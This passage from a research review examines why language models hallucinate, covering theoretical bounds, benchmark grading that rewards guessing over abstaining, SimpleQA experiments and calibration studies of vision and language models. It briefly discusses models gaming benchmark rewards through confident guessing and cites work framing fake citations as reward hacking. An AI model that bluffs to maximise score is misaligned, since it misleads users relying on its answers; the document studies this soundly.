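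This condition says little about the model's knowledge. A model that gives every possible text the same probability also has a $\delta$ of 0.

So far, calibration has meant the match between confidence and accuracy, which is a different property. The birthday guesser could give every date a confidence of 1/365. It would be right one time in 365, so its expected calibration error would be zero, although nearly all its answers would be false. The theorem shows that such a model makes false statements, but not that it is overconfident.

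The difference also explains the article's odd remark that models after post-training "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", where "poorly calibrated" means having a large $\delta$. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question makes no errors, but its training text almost always gave a date, so its $\delta$ is close to 1 and the lower bound disappears. A model can say "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in such text and still attach accurate confidence to the answers it gives.

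### Facts that appear only once

Getting a number from Theorem 1 requires knowing how many of the facts people ask about are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerned someone who appears nowhere else in the set. A new mention from the same source has about the same chance of concerning someone the training set doesn't cover.

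The model cannot learn these missing birthdays. The proof assumes that each right answer is chosen independently at random, so the date for a person missing from the training data could just as well be chosen after training. Whatever the classifier does, its error rate on that person is then one half. Missing people make up 20% of the questions, so they add 10 percentage points to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Theorem 1 doubles this, so the model's error rate is at least about 20%. The facts seen once are used only to estimate the missing share. The model may well have learned those facts, and the errors counted here are on people missing from the training data.

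Theorem 3 gives the exact version. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and let $m$ be the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon_N = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

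The correction for sample size, $\varepsilon_N$, can be large. With $\mathrm{sr} = 0.2$, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19% for a billion training examples but only 8% for a million. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that nearly reaches this lower limit. It memorises every answer in the data, guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions, and abstains at the same rate as the training text. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%, so the lower limit could be raised only slightly in that case when $\delta = 0$.

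Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because those statements reflect what the writers didn't know. A base model learns to abstain about as often as the writers did, but its knowledge has different gaps.

The bound fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text and $\mathrm{sr}$ is therefore close to zero. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relation between errors, facts seen once and $\delta$.

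The bound does not explain invented book and article references, a well-known failure of language models. Most publications appear in several places, such as journals, personal pages and other papers' reference lists, so few should count as facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. Theorem 1 allows for this, because a poor model also makes a poor classifier. Letter counting is a similar case. In the preprint's test, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text as tokens, which can hide individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

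### Why false statements are still avoidable

The lower bound applies only while $\delta$ is small, and post-training, including reinforcement learning, can make $\delta$ large. As an extreme case, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never makes a false statement because it answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, calls hallucinations avoidable for the same reason. It adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

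By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong, but one that may abstain can avoid errors by answering fewer questions. The practical difficulty is the loss of useful answers. The database example doesn't show how large that loss would be for a useful model, because the database system can answer almost nothing. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that suggests the loss is real. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output.

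### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining left gaps in its knowledge, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Over 3,650 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would score 10 points on average, while a model that abstains would score 0.

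Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score of a guess is $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero only when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold $t$ is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. An examiner can create the same incentive without penalties by giving a credit of $t$ for abstaining. Both schemes lead to the accept-or-check rule from the first section, with an error counted as $1+L$ times as bad as an abstention.

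Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as of mid-2025, to find out how common all-or-nothing grading is. The ten include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so abstaining can still score worse than a partly false answer. The review covers only headline tests. HELM, the larger collection behind one of the leaderboards, also includes tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer.

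Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much the grading rule can matter.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When told to give its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and overtook o4-mini, which then scored 20.2%. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. Without the instruction, it had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

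### Stating the penalty in the question

Exams such as the American SAT once penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, and adding questions in this form to the benchmarks that developers already report. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is high.

In February 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple form of sampling agreement, in which the model answered twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score per question without and with this check.

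| | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

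Under ordinary grading, the check lowers every model's score, because discarding a right answer reduces accuracy while preventing a wrong one leaves it unchanged. The difference between the first and third columns of scores implies that the check also cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5.

A penalty of 1 makes the check worthwhile even when the question does not mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also improves the models' scores even without the check. GPT-5, for example, goes from 0.05 to 0.18. The column with no penalty and a stated rule shows small gains because abstaining is pointless there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

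At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, even though the question stated the rule. A model that never answers would have scored 0 and beaten them all. If a share $a$ of the questions gets right answers and a share $e$ gets wrong ones, the score $a - Le$ is negative exactly when

$$\frac{a}{a+e} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Under the stated rules, an answer was worth giving only if its chance of being right was at least the threshold of 75% or 90%, but the share of given answers that were right fell below that threshold. Kalai and colleagues read this as strong overconfidence. It could also mean that the models applied the rule badly, although in all but one case they abstained more as the threshold rose.

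The experiment tests which grading rule would encourage a developer to adopt a check. Nobody trained a model on stated penalties, so the experiment doesn't show how much such training would reduce false statements. Another limitation, according to the article, is that users rarely state a threshold in their questions. A model could do well on open rubrics and still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

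### What critics dispute

Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* article has since added the SimpleQA experiments, but the proofs still describe a simplified world. Theorem 3 covers facts with no pattern, whereas a model can often narrow down a real fact, for example by guessing a person's nationality from their name. The version of Theorem 1 with questions assumes that the training data contain valid dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask. According to the preprint, this assumption is unrealistic, and error rates are expected to be even higher without it. The proofs also treat every response as right, wrong or an abstention, which leaves no place for an answer such as "probably 1912".

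The claim that benchmark scores make guessing persist is harder to assess because it is about what developers do. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but they do not measure how strongly this affects guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. Benchmarks may not be the only source of that reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also attributes it to human raters who prefer confident, fluent answers during post-training.

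Some evidence suggests that the pressure from benchmarks is limited. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scores below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a score that subtracts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Vempala, declares no competing interests. These affiliations are relevant to the paper's emphasis on public leaderboards, since developers also decide for themselves which scores to pursue, but not to whether the proofs are correct.

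Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer can only continue text plausibly. On their view, its token probabilities reflect patterns in language, and it cannot tell from them when it lacks a fact. Better grading might then teach it to say "I don't know" more often, but not to say it when it lacks the fact. They cite as evidence their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

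That result shows that an external checker can work where a suitable store of facts exists, but it doesn't show that other methods can't. The dispute is narrower than Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest, because Theorem 1 already traces the errors of base models to pretraining, regardless of architecture or grading. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model has any usable signal of its own ignorance. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it has one, since the answers it chose to give were right more than four times as often as the ones it added when told to guess. The signal is far from perfect, because more than half of the answers the model chose to give were wrong.

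## Experiments on vision models

Several years before chatbots became common, researchers were asking whether image classifiers can signal their own errors. Images suit such experiments because a researcher can damage a photograph by a known amount, or replace it with one that fits none of the labels, and measure how the classifier's confidence changes.

### Overconfident classifiers, 2017 to 2021

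*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared an old network with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet classified more images correctly, but its ECE was 16.53% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. The result was surprising because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks.

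Networks may become overconfident because of how they are trained. For each training image, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right label. A network that already gives the right label a probability of 0.9 can cut its loss from 0.105 to 0.010 by raising that probability to 0.99. Large networks can classify almost every training image correctly, and can then lower the loss further by becoming more confident. But some of their confident answers on new images are wrong. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse even as its accuracy improved. Its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose.

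Guo and colleagues also found higher ECE in networks that were deeper or wider, used batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations that speeds up training), or had less weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small). They do not claim to have shown that these features cause the miscalibration.

Their remedy was temperature scaling, the fix mentioned earlier for confidence far from the training data. With logits $z_k$ and temperature $T$, the confidence becomes

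$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. A value above 1 lowers confidence. This adjustment cut ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the ECE of two other networks from 6.28% and 5.48% to below 2%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a matrix, raised ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, this correction has 10,100 parameters, too many to fit reliably on 5,000 images.

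Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest logit, so accuracy stays the same. It also does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two labels, the image with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature $T$. With more labels, changing $T$ can reverse which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, if one image has nine other labels with logits all 4 below the top one, its confidence is 0.86 at $T = 1$ and 0.45 at $T = 2$. If a second image has one label 1.5 below the top and eight labels 10 below, its confidence is 0.82 at $T = 1$ and 0.66 at $T = 2$.

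Temperature scaling seems to have little effect in practice on how well confidence ranks a model's answers. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) measured this ranking for CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels. Temperature scaling raised the average AUROC over 13 image collections only from 0.818 to 0.820.

### Averaging over several networks

A temperature chosen on clean images may not suit damaged ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images damaged in 16 ways, including blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight damage and a much higher one under severe damage. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave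 a worse Brier score than no correction when they randomly replaced some input features.

Deep ensembles held up best on most of the tasks. An ensemble trains the same network $M$ times from different random starting points and averages the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Here $\theta_m$ stands for the parameters of network $m$. Suppose three of five networks give a blurred photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a cat rather than a dog, and the other two give it 0.05. The average is 0.59, although each network has a confidence of 0.95 in its own answer. Averaging does not help when all the networks make the same mistake.

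Bayesian methods use the same formula, but each $\theta_m$ is a draw from a distribution of parameter values that fit the training data. Researchers approximate that distribution in several ways:

- Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each parameter instead of a single value.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network each time it makes a prediction, then averages many such predictions. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 per image.
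- The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters of a finished network.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do well simply because they have more parameters. They doubled the number of filters in single networks, but accuracy and calibration did not improve on images with medium to heavy damage. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five members, although adding members up to 50 still helped. Variational inference did best on shifted versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but was hard to get working on ImageNet, so a method's success on small images is a poor guide to its value on large ones. Most methods still gave high confidence when the digit classifiers received images from a completely different dataset.

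An ensemble of five models needs five training runs and five predictions per image. This is practical for a ResNet but rarely for a large vision-language model (VLM). *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves ensembles out of its comparison for this reason. The best argument for Bayesian methods at this scale is that some avoid retraining. BayesVLM, for example, applies a Laplace approximation to an already trained CLIP model. In the comparison by Lafon and colleagues, it raised the average AUROC modestly, from 0.818 to 0.842.

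Later image models also became better calibrated without such additions. The paper usually cited for this is *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). Lafon and colleagues cite it for the observation that models like CLIP are generally less overconfident than standard classifiers, and more recent work on VLMs cites it for the finding that larger models are better calibrated under distribution shift. The link between higher accuracy and worse calibration that Guo and colleagues saw in 2017 therefore held for the networks of that period but does not hold for all networks.

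### Photographs that fit no label

A chat model that accepts images has no fixed list of labels, and its training data are so broad that few photographs are clearly out of distribution. The old tests still pose a practical problem for it, because a user may upload the wrong picture or a camera may malfunction. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, therefore tested whether VLMs notice when an image fits none of the labels in the prompt. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*

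In one example, the researchers drew random lines, presented the picture to Qwen 2.5 3B as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and asked whether it was normal or abnormal. The model described a regular rhythm with the expected waves and answered "normal". When they added a sentence to the prompt allowing the answer "unknown" for anything that did not look like an ECG, the model described a geometric figure with intersecting lines and answered "unknown".

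Wang and Nalisnick attribute such answers to the models' tendency to follow instructions strictly. When told to choose between two labels, the model chooses one. The effect of the added sentence supports this explanation, because the model evidently had the information it needed to reject the picture. The preprint gives examples of the failure but does not count how often it happens without the added sentence.

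Two larger tests allowed six models to answer "unknown". The photograph test used 3,000 images from ImageNet with the ten labels from CIFAR-10, such as cat and truck. Of these, 1,800 fitted a label and 1,200 did not. The ECG test used 500 normal ECGs, 500 abnormal ones and 500 pictures of random lines. The table shows what share of each group the models rejected. The shares for valid images are calculated from the precision and recall in the preprint.

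| | Photographs that fit no label | Photographs that fit a label | Random lines | Genuine ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

On ordinary photographs, newer and larger models did better. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 97% of the unsuitable images, compared with 76% for Qwen 2 7B, a model of about the same size from the previous generation. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the share rose from 78% for the smallest model to 99% for the largest. All six models came out between July 2024 and February 2025, so current models may well do better.

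The ECG results do not follow the same pattern. The largest Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini rejected every picture of random lines, but they also rejected most of the genuine ECGs. The test counts rejecting a genuine ECG as a mistake. However, the prompt also told the models to answer "unknown" if they could not classify the signal, and a model that cannot read an ECG ought to decline. Qwen 2 7B scored nearly perfectly, but its score only measures whether it can tell ECGs from random lines, not whether it can tell a healthy heart from a diseased one.

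### Ambiguous images

An image can also show one of the classes but be too unclear to label. Wang and Nalisnick damaged 1,000 photographs with noise, blur, pixelation and a method that mixes in other patterns. When asked only for a label, the models became less accurate as the damage increased. When also told to reject images they could not classify confidently, they rejected more of the badly damaged ones and were much more accurate on the rest. For one very noisy picture of a cat, Llama 3.2 11B answered "dog" to the plain prompt, while Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the classes applied. With the added instruction, all six models answered "unknown".

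This is a cheap remedy, but it gives only a yes or no. The user cannot set a threshold to match the cost of an error, and for Llama and Qwen 2 the results depended on how the prompt was worded. Wang and Nalisnick therefore propose a numerical measure called caption diversity. The model describes the same image 20 times with some randomness, and another model converts each caption into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of captions:

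$$d = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If all the captions mean the same thing, $d$ is 0. On damaged photographs, caption diversity rose with the amount of damage, and the images a model rejected had more diverse captions than the images it labelled.

Neither approach worked on galaxy images. Galaxy Zoo is a collection of telescope images that volunteers sorted by shape, with a record of how much they agreed on each one. Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to sort 5,000 of these images into four types. Accuracy fell sharply on images that the volunteers disagreed about, but letting the models reject images helped only marginally. Caption diversity and the models' agreement over repeated answers both stayed flat as the volunteers' disagreement rose. For example, a model might describe a faint galaxy in nearly the same words every time, even though people could not agree whether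 it had spiral arms.

This is probably because a model must learn what distinguishes the types before it can detect that an image lies between them. A low uncertainty score therefore suggests a clear image when the subject is familiar to the model, but otherwise it may only mean that the model failed to detect the ambiguity.

In a broader comparison, *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to test 18 VLMs on six datasets and also found that the benefit of scale depends on the task. Larger models gave better uncertainty estimates, but estimates were worse on mathematics and reasoning tasks than on other tasks. Some of the larger models' advantage may come from their higher accuracy, since a more accurate model generally needs fewer answers in its conformal set to reach the same coverage.

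### Stated and internal confidence

An instruction to reject unclear images relies on what the model writes. With an open model, users can also read the token probabilities, which may contain information that the text does not. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the written answers and token probabilities of Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, which are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

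The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways that imitate faults in phone photographs, including motion blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths. With the undamaged originals, that made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models. Ferdous prompted the models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For the internal measure of confidence, Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

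Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, regardless of accuracy. SmolVLM usually gave no confidence figure. In a small trial of three prompts, the best prompt produced a usable number in only one of five attempts.

The two measures also differed in how well they ranked Qwen2-VL's right answers above its wrong ones:

| Condition | Wrong answers (of about 100) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
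|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On undamaged photographs the model made about one mistake, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that this one answer had lower confidence than about 91 of the 99 right ones. A different mistake could have given a very different figure. The table's rows for motion blur, lost resolution and moderate low light are stronger evidence, because each has seven or eight mistakes and the 95% confidence intervals for the two measures do not overlap. The internal measure was weaker in SmolVLM, where its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 and in several conditions could not be distinguished from chance.

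Both confidence measures failed in severe low light, where the photographs kept 15% of their brightness and had added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy dropped from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its internal confidence by only 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy dropped from 0.97 to 0.42, and its internal confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A confidence threshold set on ordinary photographs would have accepted most of these wrong answers.

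Temperature scaling made calibration worse in severe low light. Ferdous fitted $T$ on undamaged photographs, where the model was underconfident: it was right 99% of the time, but its confidence was about 0.90. The best value of $T$ was 0.5, which raises confidence. In a two-way choice, this value squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.90 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.988 (81 to 1). The ECE on undamaged photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002, but the same $T$ raised the ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. Ovadia and colleagues found the same weakness in 2019 in an older kind of model.

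The study has a single author and covers one dataset and two small models. Ferdous acknowledges that the near-constant 0.90 may partly come from the wording of the prompt, and that the gap between stated and internal confidence may narrow in larger models. Outsiders often cannot see the token probabilities of large commercial VLMs. In 2025, Borszukovszki and colleagues tested three of these models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, using only stated confidence. According to Ferdous's summary, the models remained overconfident throughout and their ECE rose with the amount of damage, but models that refused more often were better calibrated. A multiple-choice format does not let a model refuse, so the low-light result may overstate how often a model would answer wrongly if it could decline.

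In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model's internal confidence can change while its answer stays the same.

### Predicting CLIP's errors

When a model's own confidence is unreliable, an engineer can train a second model to predict its mistakes. Lafon and colleagues did this for CLIP, which converts an image and each candidate label into vectors and measures how similar the image is to each label. CLIP multiplies these similarities by a constant learned in training, then uses a softmax to turn them into probabilities. The highest probability serves as its confidence. This confidence can be high for a wrong label when two labels are close in meaning, as when CLIP mistakes an Eskimo dog for a Siberian husky.

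ViLU is a small network that learns to predict whether CLIP's answer is right. It trains on examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers and leaves CLIP unchanged. It takes three inputs: the image vector, the vector of the label CLIP chose, and a blend of all the candidate labels weighted by their relevance to the image. All three inputs contribute. On ImageNet, a version that used only the image had an AUROC of 0.787, worse than the 0.808 of CLIP's own confidence. Adding the chosen label raised it to 0.888, and adding the blend raised it to 0.895. The blend mattered more when the candidates were captions that changed from batch to batch, raising the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.952.

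ViLU's AUROC averaged 0.932 over the 13 collections, compared with 0.818 for CLIP's own confidence. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images on which CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time. ViLU's AUROC there was 0.988, compared with 0.641 for CLIP's confidence.

Those results come from training a separate ViLU on labelled images from each collection. Someone who has such images could also use them to improve the classifier, which might be more useful when its accuracy is 35.8%. Predicting errors on collections ViLU has not seen is harder. To test this, Lafon and colleagues trained one version on a large general set of captioned images and applied it to 12 other collections. They measured the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. ViLU averaged 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for CLIP's own confidence. They describe ViLU as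 consistently better in this test, but their table shows it doing worse on four of the 12 collections. The widest of these gaps was on photographs of cars, where ViLU's rate was 84.1% and CLIP's was 73.4%.

Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism. In their example, ViLU works on ordinary photographs of a lynx but assigns high uncertainty to cartoons of one, whether or not CLIP labels them correctly. They propose a method that models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of image vectors and moves the clouds to match unlabelled images as they arrive. For each new image, it computes how far the image lies from all the clouds and how evenly it falls between them.

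Zhou and colleagues report that this outperforms earlier methods, including under distribution shift. The adjustments depend on the model's own predictions of each new image's class, so they could go wrong when most of those predictions are wrong. The distance measure is also a density estimate, which is useful only if the vectors already separate what matters (see the section on unfamiliar inputs).

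### Synthetic damage and real photographs

Most of these experiments use photographs damaged by a computer. Researchers know the right label and can compare the model's confidence on the same photograph with and without the damage, so they can attribute any change to the damage alone. Photographs that were poor when taken would differ from good ones in many other ways, such as what they show and who took them.

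The disadvantage is that the results depend on which kinds of damage the researcher includes. In the food experiment, Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 0.87 or higher for every type of damage except low light. Borszukovszki and colleagues used noise, blur and compression, which would not have revealed the low-light failure. Ferdous points out that even the darkened photographs only approximate ones taken in the dark.

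Some distribution shifts involve no damage to the image. A cartoon lynx is sharp, and a telescope image can be ambiguous because the galaxy itself is hard to classify. The models that Wang and Nalisnick tested did well on noisy photographs of everyday objects but failed on galaxies, so good results on synthetic noise do not guarantee good results on specialist images. The training data of large VLMs also very likely already include damaged pictures like those used in these tests.

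Photographs with real faults are a useful complement to deliberately damaged images. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 600 examples from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people seeking help with what was in front of them. It sorts them by whether the uncertainty comes from the image, the question or a mismatch between the two. The source matters because the user needs to take a new photograph if the label on a medicine bottle is blurred, but reword the question if it is vague. Damaging images alone cannot test whether a model can tell these cases apart.

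## Experiments on a language model's own confidence

A language model that answers in text provides both token probabilities and a stated confidence, as the small vision-language models in the food experiment did. Researchers can also ask it afterwards whether its answer is true. All three estimates need only one answer per question, so they take far less computation than methods that sample many answers. Since 2022, researchers have tested them on large sets of exam questions. The results depend heavily on the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the questions.

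### The probability of a sentence

An answer's token probability depends on its length and applies to only one wording. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "The capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.3, although the two sentences are equally likely to be true. A false sentence can also have a high probability if many people have written it.

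To correct for length, researchers often take the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $n$ tokens:

$$c = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

In a long answer, one improbable token barely lowers the mean, even if the answer's correctness depends on it. If an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, $c$ is 0.99. If one of them is instead a date with a probability of 0.3, $c$ falls only to 0.978, although the answer is probably wrong.

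*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with multiple-choice questions, which seem to avoid the first two because the answer is a single letter. If a model reasons in writing first and concludes "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Token probabilities were available for three of the models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. They tended to be higher than the models' stated confidence and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

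### Early results

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also introduced P(True), a follow-up question about whether the model's own answer is true. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated but that its calibration was much worse after post-training.

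That made token probabilities less attractive for chatbots, which are post-trained. Tian and colleagues (2023) suggested asking the model to state its confidence as a number, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that the stated numbers were usually too high and, like people's estimates, tended to be round.

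### Eighty models on one exam

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Tao, Dong and colleagues compared three uncertainty estimates across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. They used one prompt to ask each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging words where it was unsure, so all three estimates for a question came from the same response.

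Tao and colleagues measured hedging by removing the stated confidence figure from each answer and having another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the rest sounded. In the examples they gave Llama 4 Maverick, an answer beginning "I think" had a rating of 0.8 and a refusal to answer had a rating of 0.

On average, hedging did best, with an expected calibration error (ECE) and an AUROC each roughly 10% better than those of the next-best method. The results for individual models are less uniform:

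| Model | Accuracy | Number: ECE | Number: AUROC | Tokens: ECE | Tokens: AUROC | Hedging: ECE | Hedging: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.846 | 0.055 | 0.776 | – | – | 0.094 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.748 | 0.074 | 0.684 | 0.166 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.081 | 0.790 | 0.164 | 0.703 | 0.097 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.449 | 0.361 | 0.599 | 0.366 | 0.539 | 0.334 | 0.755 |
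| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.579 | 0.570 | 0.356 | 0.763 |

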